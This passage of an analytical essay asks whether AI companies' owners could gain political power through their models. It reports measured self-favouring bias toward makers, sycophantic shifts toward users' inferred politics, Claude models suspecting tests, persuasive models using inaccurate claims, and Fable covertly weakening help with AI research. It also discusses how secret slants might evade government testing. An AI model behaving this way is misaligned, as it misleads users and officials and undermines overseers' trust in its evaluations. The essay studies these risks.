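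Their partiality score compares two gaps. Suppose that grades run from 0 (entirely unfavourable) to 1 (entirely favourable), and that Fellmere AI, the invented company, is in the study. Fellmere's models average 0.60 on stories about Fellmere and 0.50 on stories about other companies. That gap of 0.10 might only mean that Fellmere's bad news is milder than everyone else's. But rival companies' models average 0.45 on the Fellmere stories and 0.50 on the others, so they consider Fellmere's news slightly worse. The partiality score is the difference between the two gaps:

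(0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.15.

The real calculation also allows for differences between individual models, stories, requests and graders. A score of 1 would mean a model was always as kind as possible to its maker and as harsh as possible to everyone else. No usable model could come near that, so even a small score may matter.

| Company | Partiality score | 95% confidence interval | Scores of its three models |
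|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 | +0.130 to +0.183 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 | +0.048 to +0.133 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 | +0.037 to +0.057 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 | +0.031 to +0.047 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 | −0.003 to +0.015 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 | −0.026 to +0.017 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 | −0.025 to 0.000 |

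The first four scores are very unlikely to be due to chance. Finke and Casper reshuffled the unexplained variation in the grades a million times, and almost none of the reshuffles produced a gap as large as the real one. They found no evidence of partiality at Alibaba, Meta or Google.

On the graders' five-point scale, xAI's score amounts to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to about 0.14. Answers to the same story vary for many other reasons, so a reader would struggle to notice either in a single conversation, and measuring the difference took thousands of graded answers.

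The score cannot show whose judgment was fairer. In the Fellmere example, Fellmere's models may have been too kind, or the rivals may have been too harsh on a competitor. xAI's stories also tended to be the most damaging, which left its models more room to be lenient. But that can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek came second with some of the mildest stories.

Some of the partiality appeared as doubt that a story was real. A keyword search found such doubt in 22% of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. The scores hardly changed when Finke and Casper adjusted for the models' knowledge cutoff dates, which could reasonably explain doubt about later news.

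At all four partial companies, the newest and most capable model had the lowest score or tied for it. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. At OpenAI, the difference between GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4o was 0.001. DeepSeek's scores rose from 0.065 to 0.133 before falling to 0.048 in its latest model, which doesn't look like steady improvement. The preregistered plan also didn't include comparing individual models.

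Newer models may also be better at recognising tests. Two Claude models said in at least 23 answers that someone might be testing them, for instance to see whether they would accept a fabricated document. If a model behaves more impartially when it suspects a test, its score will understate its partiality in ordinary use. In these answers, however, the suspicion may have made the models more partial, because it gave them a reason to dismiss bad news about Anthropic.

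Answers from the same two models sometimes included a warning that Anthropic had made the model and that the user should read its analysis with that in mind. No other model in the study produced this warning. The warning doesn't remove the bias, but it gives the user a reason to look for a second opinion.

### Why a model might protect its maker

Finke and Casper's results do not show whether the partiality was deliberate, accidental or a habit the models developed by themselves. Only deliberate partiality involves somebody deciding to use a model for the company's benefit, which is a premise of the argument about owners.

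The best evidence of intent would be a written instruction, such as a guideline telling raters to reward gentle answers about the company. The study seems to have tested the versions sold to developers, which normally run without the consumer apps' system prompts. If so, the cause is more likely to be training than a prompt. Anthropic's published request that Claude avoid harming the company's reputation is limited evidence of intent, because it concerns harm from Claude's own actions. A model that accurately summarises a critical news story has not caused the problem the story describes, though a model might apply the request too broadly.

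A company could test the accidental explanation by training two small models that differ only in whether their data includes employees' internal writing. If only the model trained on that writing favoured the company, the writing would be the likely cause. Instructions could also unintentionally lead a model to favour its maker. OpenAI's specification tells the assistant to consider the company's broader goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting its principles, and a model might conclude that a scandal at OpenAI would hinder that goal.

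If the models developed the habit of favoring their makers without being trained to, it should depend on which company they identify as their maker. Researchers could test this by telling Claude that Google made it and checking whether it became more favorable to Google. Such a change still wouldn't prove that the habit arose without training, since a company might have trained the model to favor whoever made it. To find out whether training caused the habit, the company would have to test copies saved at different stages of training and see when the habit appeared.

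Google's and Meta's models showed no partiality toward their makers, which is evidence against one version of this explanation, that every capable model that knows its maker comes to protect it. If the explanation holds at all, the tendency seems to depend also on something else that differs between companies.

Even if a company deliberately trained its model to favour the company, that would not amount to a political programme. Answers that excuse slow customer service at Anthropic don't support any position on taxes, immigration or who should win an election. A company might want flattering answers just to sell more subscriptions, regardless of its owner's politics.

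A model's partiality toward its maker matters politically when the state has to decide how to treat the company. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was given the story about OpenAI's allegation and asked whether DeepSeek should face more regulation, it answered that the allegation was not a valid reason. That may be a sensible answer, since the allegation was unproven and came from a competitor. But a legislator who used the model for advice about regulating DeepSeek would be relying on a product whose maker has a stake in the decision. Such partiality could help an owner keep political power, but it isn't evidence of how the owner would use that power.

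### Whose ideology a model reflects

To learn about models' politics more broadly, researchers have to test them on subjects other than their makers. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations, testing each model in those it supported.

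The researchers first gave each model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this rather than ask for the model's opinion directly because models often change their answers when a questionnaire is reworded. They also labelled the people described, using 61 tags for causes those people supported or opposed, such as environmentalism or the European Union, to see which causes each model tended to favour.

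Ratings of political figures differed clearly by the models' country of origin. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. On average, models also rated critics of China lower when answering in Chinese, and their answers in Russian were more critical of the West.

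Models from companies in the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. In China, Baidu's model leaned towards the state's economic priorities, while Alibaba's had a more international outlook.

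Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people will use the models (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

The "creators" in the study's title are companies and countries, not individual owners. The difference between Gemini and Grok probably doesn't reflect a difference between Google's leadership and Musk, because the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. If Grok's position came from Musk's opinions, it would be odd for models from two companies he doesn't control to have similar positions. The study also used Grok 1.5, an early version released before the incidents of 2025.

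Several things other than an owner's order could produce the same pattern. A Chinese company trains on more Chinese text and has to obey Chinese law. Its staff and raters grew up with different ideas about which leaders deserve respect. A company that sells mainly at home may also adapt to what its customers expect, as Buyl and colleagues suggest Baidu may have done. They did not try to identify causes, because most developers publish too little about how they make their models.

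Because each model graded its own descriptions, some of the difference between two models may come from how they read a text rather than how they wrote it. Using the same grader for all the descriptions would help to separate the two.

To connect a model's slant with its owner, researchers would need to see the slant follow the owner's wishes over time, so the July 2025 changes to Grok's prompts are better evidence about Musk's influence than any comparison between Grok and Gemini could be.

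### Left, right and the person asking

Most tests of American politics place the leading models somewhat left of centre. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found this on three questionnaires given to six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. The longest questionnaire had 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had already asked the public, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

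Grok may not share the liberal lean of the other models tested. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on role-played scenarios, using a scale from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much between scenarios that its average was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A left-of-centre lean shared by so many companies' models is poor evidence of any one owner's aims. Zuckerberg, the directors of OpenAI's charity and the founder of a Chinese hedge fund are unlikely to have given their staff the same political instructions. A shared cause, such as similar training text or raters with similar tastes, seems more plausible.

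Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the lean depended heavily on who seemed to be asking. They repeated the 500 most partisan questions after adding a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from between 70% and 77% to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to between 85% and 93%. This change may have been smaller partly because the models' answers were already close to those of Democrats.

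The models seem to have made assumptions about users who gave no identity. The researchers also asked them which answer the user wanted to hear, and without any clue about the user's politics, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. They often guessed that the user was a researcher or pollster, apparently because of the multiple-choice format. A standard test of political slant may therefore partly measure how a model responds to someone it assumes is a researcher or pollster.

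This also happens outside American politics. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on opposing statements about Brazilian politics, with and without a hint that the user was on the left or right. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that all 21 shifted towards the user's side.

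A model that agrees with conservatives and progressives alike mostly strengthens the views they already have, so an owner who wanted to move everyone in one direction would have to overcome this tendency. But the tendency also makes slant harder to measure. An auditor who asks questions as an anonymous researcher may learn little about how the model answers a minister when the system prompt describes her job and party. A fair test would have to present the model with several plausible users and check whether it leaned the same way with all of them.

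### Whether a biased model changes decisions

A slanted model gives its owner little power unless it changes people's minds. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* with 299 Americans, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant talked to one of three versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers secretly instructed one version to be liberal and another to be conservative, and left the third neutral.

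In the first task, participants gave their opinion on a little-known subject, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), discussed it with the model and then gave their opinion again. On subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger move towards the conservative position as those who talked to the neutral one. Republicans also became less favourable to these subjects after talking to the liberal model.

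In the second task, participants played a city mayor who divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the model and then made a final one. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

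The biased models emphasised different things from the neutral one, but did not use noticeably different persuasion techniques. The conservative model wrote more about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model wrote more about equality and vulnerable residents. Neither needed to say anything false to do this, so a fact-checker might have found nothing wrong.

About 54% of the participants who talked to a biased model recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected people from it, although the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A warning label may therefore help less than one would hope. People who said they knew more than average about AI were influenced somewhat less on a few measures.

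These were large effects from short conversations, typically about five messages. But the researchers had given the models strong, explicit political instructions, including what to argue on particular subjects, and they measured the effects immediately after the conversations. The study shows that an explicitly partisan instruction, hidden from the user, can change a decision, but not how much a model with a slight lean would change one.

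### AI against expert persuaders

A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested how persuasive current models are when told to persuade. It included four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

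The table gives each group's effect in points on that scale, compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
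| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the subjects, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making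 things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Much of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers asked the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

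An effect of 1.9 points is notable so long after a single conversation, and people may have many conversations. But these participants were paid to read every message, whereas most voters can stop reading. People who reply to a follow-up survey may also differ from those who don't, although the researchers' checks suggested that this did not explain the AI's remaining lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such persuasive power could benefit the companies that supply the models. If both sides in a campaign use the same few models, those companies gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. An outright refusal would be easy to see, but an owner could better hide the preference by having the model make a weaker case for one side, much as Anthropic's Fable briefly gave weaker help with AI research without telling users. Someone could check for this by asking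 the model to argue each side and counting the claims. If a model regularly offered 37 claims for one party's policy and 20 for the other's, the difference would probably matter to readers.

### From persuasion to advice

Researchers instructed the models in both experiments to take a side. In ordinary use, a person asks what a law does or which arguments people make about it, and any lean shows up only in what the model includes. The closest evidence on ordinary use comes from the neutral model in Fisher and colleagues' study. On subjects that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position, even though nobody had told it to. The model may have had a slight lean, or people may become more favourable to wildlife protection, one of the subjects, once they learn what it involves. The study had no group that read about the subject without using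 AI, so it can't separate these two explanations.

A slight effect would be very hard to measure. Suppose that a model's ordinary lean moves opinion by a twentieth of the 12.9 points that the deliberate persuaders achieved, or about 0.65 of a point. If people's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for their earlier opinions, an experiment would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is more than four times as many people as took part in all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments combined. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a test on its own service without outsiders knowing.

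An effect of that size would rarely decide how one person votes, but it could matter in a close election if the model reached enough undecided voters and all the conversations pushed the same way. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and opposing campaigns, though, and the effect of a conversation in spring may be mostly gone by autumn.

An effect that fades within a month can still matter when the user is an official. A civil servant who asks a model to compare two bids may act on the answer the same afternoon. The model may also influence a decision without persuading anyone. If it leaves an option out of a briefing, the minister who reads the briefing cannot choose that option unless somebody else mentions it.

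Of these experiments, the budget task is the closest to advising an official, and nearly half the participants asked the model what it thought they should do. But they were members of the public playing a mayor for a few minutes. A real mayor knows the city, has a finance department and expects complaints from the schools if their budget falls, which should make a mayor harder to sway on familiar subjects. These advantages would help less with a technical question that nobody at city hall understands.

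Offices have usually had some protection from their advisers' biases because advisers differ. One economist overestimates the benefits of a road and another underestimates them, so some of the errors cancel out. Finke and Casper note that every copy of a model has the same biases. If a hundred officials consult a hundred advisers who each err by five points in random directions, the average error will usually be about half a point. If they all consult one model that errs by five points in one direction, it will be five points.

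## Who has the upper hand when a state depends on a private model

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in 2026 the government tried to stop using them. That attempt is the best available evidence on premise 4, the claim that states rely on private models for functions that carry power. The premise matters because an owner gains little by shaping a model that a state can quickly drop.

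### What officials and soldiers use the models for

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies that acted on the order included the Treasury, the State Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

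Much of these agencies' work with Claude was probably office work, such as summarising documents and writing code, where a refusal is mostly a nuisance. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude would not answer some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Biased answers could matter more, for example if a model summarised thousands of public comments on a proposed rule and understated one side.

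The national-security uses matter more. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the National Security Agency used Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

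AI can also help choose targets without picking them itself. An Associated Press investigation in 2025 described how the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could then check against its own targeting systems. A mistranslation could help put someone on a target list.

A model's bias matters most politically when the model selects what a person sees. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 intercepted messages and asks a model for the 50 most alarming. If the model tends to treat one foreign government as hostile, those 50 will make that government look more dangerous, and nobody will read the other 9,950.

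A refusal matters most when there is no time to find a substitute, as in a cyberattack or a military operation under way. It also matters when the task is politically contested. If officials want to search millions of citizens' records for critics of the government and have too few people to do it by hand, a model that refuses may stop them.

### Replacement time, rivals and copies

Three things determine how much a state depends on a supplier: how long the state would need to replace it, whether a rival offers a comparable model, and whether the state holds a copy that the supplier cannot change or switch off.

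Several civilian agencies replaced Claude or did without it almost immediately. The government's personnel office blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, which would have ended on 1 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives the eventual deadline as 30 September, seven months after Trump's order.

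The Pentagon also had, in effect, its own copy of a model. After Anthropic delivers the finished model, Claude Gov, to the department or a contractor, it runs on systems that Anthropic cannot reach, so the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. But the independence a copy gives a customer is mostly temporary, because newer models overtake it within months.

| Customer and supplier | Time to replace | Rivals | Could the supplier switch it off? |
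|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies and Claude, 2026 | Days at several agencies | Several | Probably, where staff used the ordinary commercial service |
| The Pentagon and Claude, 2026 | Seven months allowed | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others | No, once it had delivered a model |
| Ukraine's forces and Starlink, 2022 | No replacement on that scale | None comparable | Yes, area by area |
| An Israeli intelligence unit and Microsoft, 2025 | Days to weeks, by press accounts | Amazon, Google | Yes |

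By these measures Ukraine was far more dependent on its supplier than the Pentagon was.

### Setting the terms: Anthropic and the Pentagon

An owner can have the power to set a state customer's terms of use, withdraw the service, and change how the model behaves. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the terms of use.

Harris and Cho cite an Anthropic statement that its models were on classified networks by June 2024, a year before the date Fried gives. The Pentagon granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed the agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans.

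In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI site. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts from December to March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

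Relations worsened when an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's part in an operation. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael took the question as a challenge to the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

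Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to the military and a product it could not do without.

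Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump posted his order at 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth soon announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own deal that weekend, and other rivals followed by May. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly negotiated "safety theater". If he was right, his refusal did little more than change who supplied the Pentagon. But if the safeguards were real, the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI the kind of limit for which it had punished Anthropic.

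Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two separate laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and they reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reason to believe that Anthropic would do so. She also concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by seeking to make a public example of a critic.

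The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two to one. It rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He considered manipulation certain because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

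The two courts also disagreed about motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority in Washington found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and its designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read the Act as requiring malicious intent.

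The majority's reading is broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that it might cover a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government that doesn't pay. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower kind of threat.

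On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work, while other federal agencies may still use it.

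Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. This seems to conflict with RedState's account, which lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

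Anthropic gained little control over the Pentagon by setting terms. It kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the military went on using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. A supplier's terms bind a state only if the state agrees to them and then either honors them or cannot hide a breach.

### Withdrawing the service: Starlink and Microsoft

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best-known case of an owner deciding whether a state's forces could use something they needed, though it is not an AI model. SpaceX switched it on in Ukraine in February 2022, within hours of a Ukrainian minister's public request. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to fly drones and direct artillery.

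That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Elon Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, so that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that the area had no coverage, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it there because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Isaacson then accepted that he had been wrong about the order.

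Reuters published a more serious allegation in July 2025. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including parts of Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. At least a hundred terminals lost service, troops lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to encircle a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk had said earlier that he would never do such a thing.

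The Kherson allegation relies on unnamed sources, so it remains unproven. Accounts of the Crimean case differ, but Musk himself says he made the decision. A private citizen of another country therefore determined whether a Ukrainian attack could go ahead, and Ukraine had no other supplier to ask. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which made the supply less dependent on Musk's goodwill.

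Microsoft's withdrawal had less effect. In August 2025 the Guardian, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet and a Hebrew one reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. On 25 September it announced it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

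By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data and planned to take it to Amazon. Israeli officials said the cut-off did no operational damage. Microsoft kept selling cybersecurity and other services to Israel. The withdrawal may have embarrassed the unit, but it probably did not stop the surveillance, because other large cloud companies were available.

These cases suggest that a supplier's power to withdraw depends much more on the customer's alternatives than on the supplier's size. SpaceX in 2022 was far smaller than Microsoft in 2025, yet its owner had more influence over what his customer could do.

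### Altering the model's behaviour

There is no publicly documented case of an owner secretly changing a frontier model to influence a state that uses it. The known changes to Grok affected the public version. SpaceX now also supplies the Pentagon, but nobody has shown that a politically motivated instruction reached a government system.

The US government has nevertheless argued in court that an owner might do this. Michael warned in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government abandoned this claim once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered. It argued instead that the company might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a model before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. This is close to premises 3 and 5 of the argument about owners, except that the customer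 is different.

The evidence behind it was weak. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied on the model's refusal of CDC prompts and on the claim that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Neither episode involved a secret change. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that anyone introduced the refusals maliciously. She also treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation.

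Anthropic could more plausibly change a Claude model before delivery than afterwards, because a delivered model stays as it is and Anthropic has to train a replacement to update it. Each replacement is an opportunity to introduce a slant. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version without Anthropic's supervision, comparing its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. These tests should catch a model that suddenly refuses to plan an air strike, but a slight bias in how it describes two foreign governments would be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

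The lack of a documented case should lower the estimate of how often this happens, but by less than it would for a public chatbot. Millions of people can compare the answers they get from Grok, while only people with a clearance can see a model's output on a classified network, and they could not easily publish what they found.

### What a state can do to an owner

The discussion so far treats the state as the party at risk. The opposite view is that owners are the weaker side, because a government can compel, exclude, regulate or take over any company within its territory. Anthropic's experience in 2026 strongly supports this view.

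The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Using it would have taken the decision about terms away from Anthropic altogether. Trump separately threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. After the designation, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what it meant for them, and the company told Judge Lin that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

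The government went further in June. Three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, an export-control directive required the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Fried explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, reportedly after Anthropic had agreed to stronger safeguards and to let officials see future models before release. No owner has taken comparable action against the US government. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as further evidence that companies and officials need a more stable system of regulation.

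Other governments had no say in the suspension, which a French state advisory council called "the materialization of the kill switch". In practice, either Anthropic or the American government could cut off a European ministry that used Fable, because Washington could order the cutoff even if Anthropic, the ministry's only supplier, wanted to keep serving it. Foreign states may therefore have less reason to worry about an American owner's political aims than about those of the American government.

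The US government's power also has limits. Judge Lin blocked the ban on all business with Anthropic, and the company later held a record share offering in November. Harris and Cho note that public use of Claude surged after the dispute. The government also still wanted the company's technology. In April, while its lawyers were defending the designation, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it.

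In an open conflict, the American state looks stronger than any one owner, at least while rivals are willing to take the contract. But a state can only punish conduct it knows about. The government could react to Anthropic's limits within days because they were in a contract. It would have had nothing to react to if the company had accepted "all lawful uses" and secretly trained its next model to resist some of them.

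### Soft nationalisation

Some writers think governments are already taking control of frontier developers without buying or seizing them. In this process, called soft nationalisation, the company stays in private hands while the state gains authority over who may use its models and when it may release them. The Cairo Review argues that this is under way in the United States and describes it as a series of stages.

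The state first learns about the developer's work through reports, tests and information about large computing clusters. It then requires permission for some activities, such as giving outsiders access to a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. Next, it brings the developer into its own operations through classified projects and priority access to computing. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these steps disappoint the government, or after a crisis such as a sudden Chinese breakthrough. Until then, disputes over compensation, intellectual property and the constitution make a takeover unattractive.

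Events in 2026 fit the first two stages fairly well. An executive order in June created a process for officials to examine new models before release. Fried describes this as a requirement, whereas The Cairo Review describes a voluntary 30-day process. The difference may matter less than it seems, because several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access either way. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the administration's request.

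It is less clear that "nationalisation" is the right word. Governments inspect aircraft before they fly without nationalising the manufacturers. Control has also been improvised and shared with other companies. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, reportedly told officials about the way around Fable's safeguards that led to the June directive. A cloud provider and a government together decided, perhaps without fully intending to, whether a developer could sell its product.

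The bigger gap for the argument about owners is that this kind of control concerns dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model can hack a power station doesn't show officials whether it favours a party or its owner. The third stage could even strengthen the owner's position. Once a developer's staff hold security clearances and an agency uses the company's models in its daily work, the state has more authority over the company but also more to lose by replacing it.

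A state that owned a developer outright would still depend on the people who work there. The Cairo Review observes that the Chinese government has ample power to take over the country's leading developers but prefers to steer them, because a seized company might lose its best researchers and fall behind. The US government would face the same problem, and researchers in the United States could more easily move to a competitor or abroad.

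### The East India Company

Gautam Mukunda's comparison of AI developers with the East India Company is useful because Britain eventually nationalised the company. The company received a royal charter in 1600 to trade in Asia. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which made it a government as well as a business owned by shareholders.

The analogy with the East India Company holds in several respects besides the gradual growth of its power. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and from 1767 the Treasury relied on its payments of £400,000 a year, so the people who might have restrained it had reasons not to. Parliament's response also looks much like soft nationalisation. In 1773, after the company had come close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it money and required it to show ministers its correspondence. In 1784 Parliament set up a board to direct the company's political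 decisions, but left the trade and most appointments to the directors. The company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. In 1858, after a great rebellion, the Crown took over its territories, 85 years after serious oversight began.

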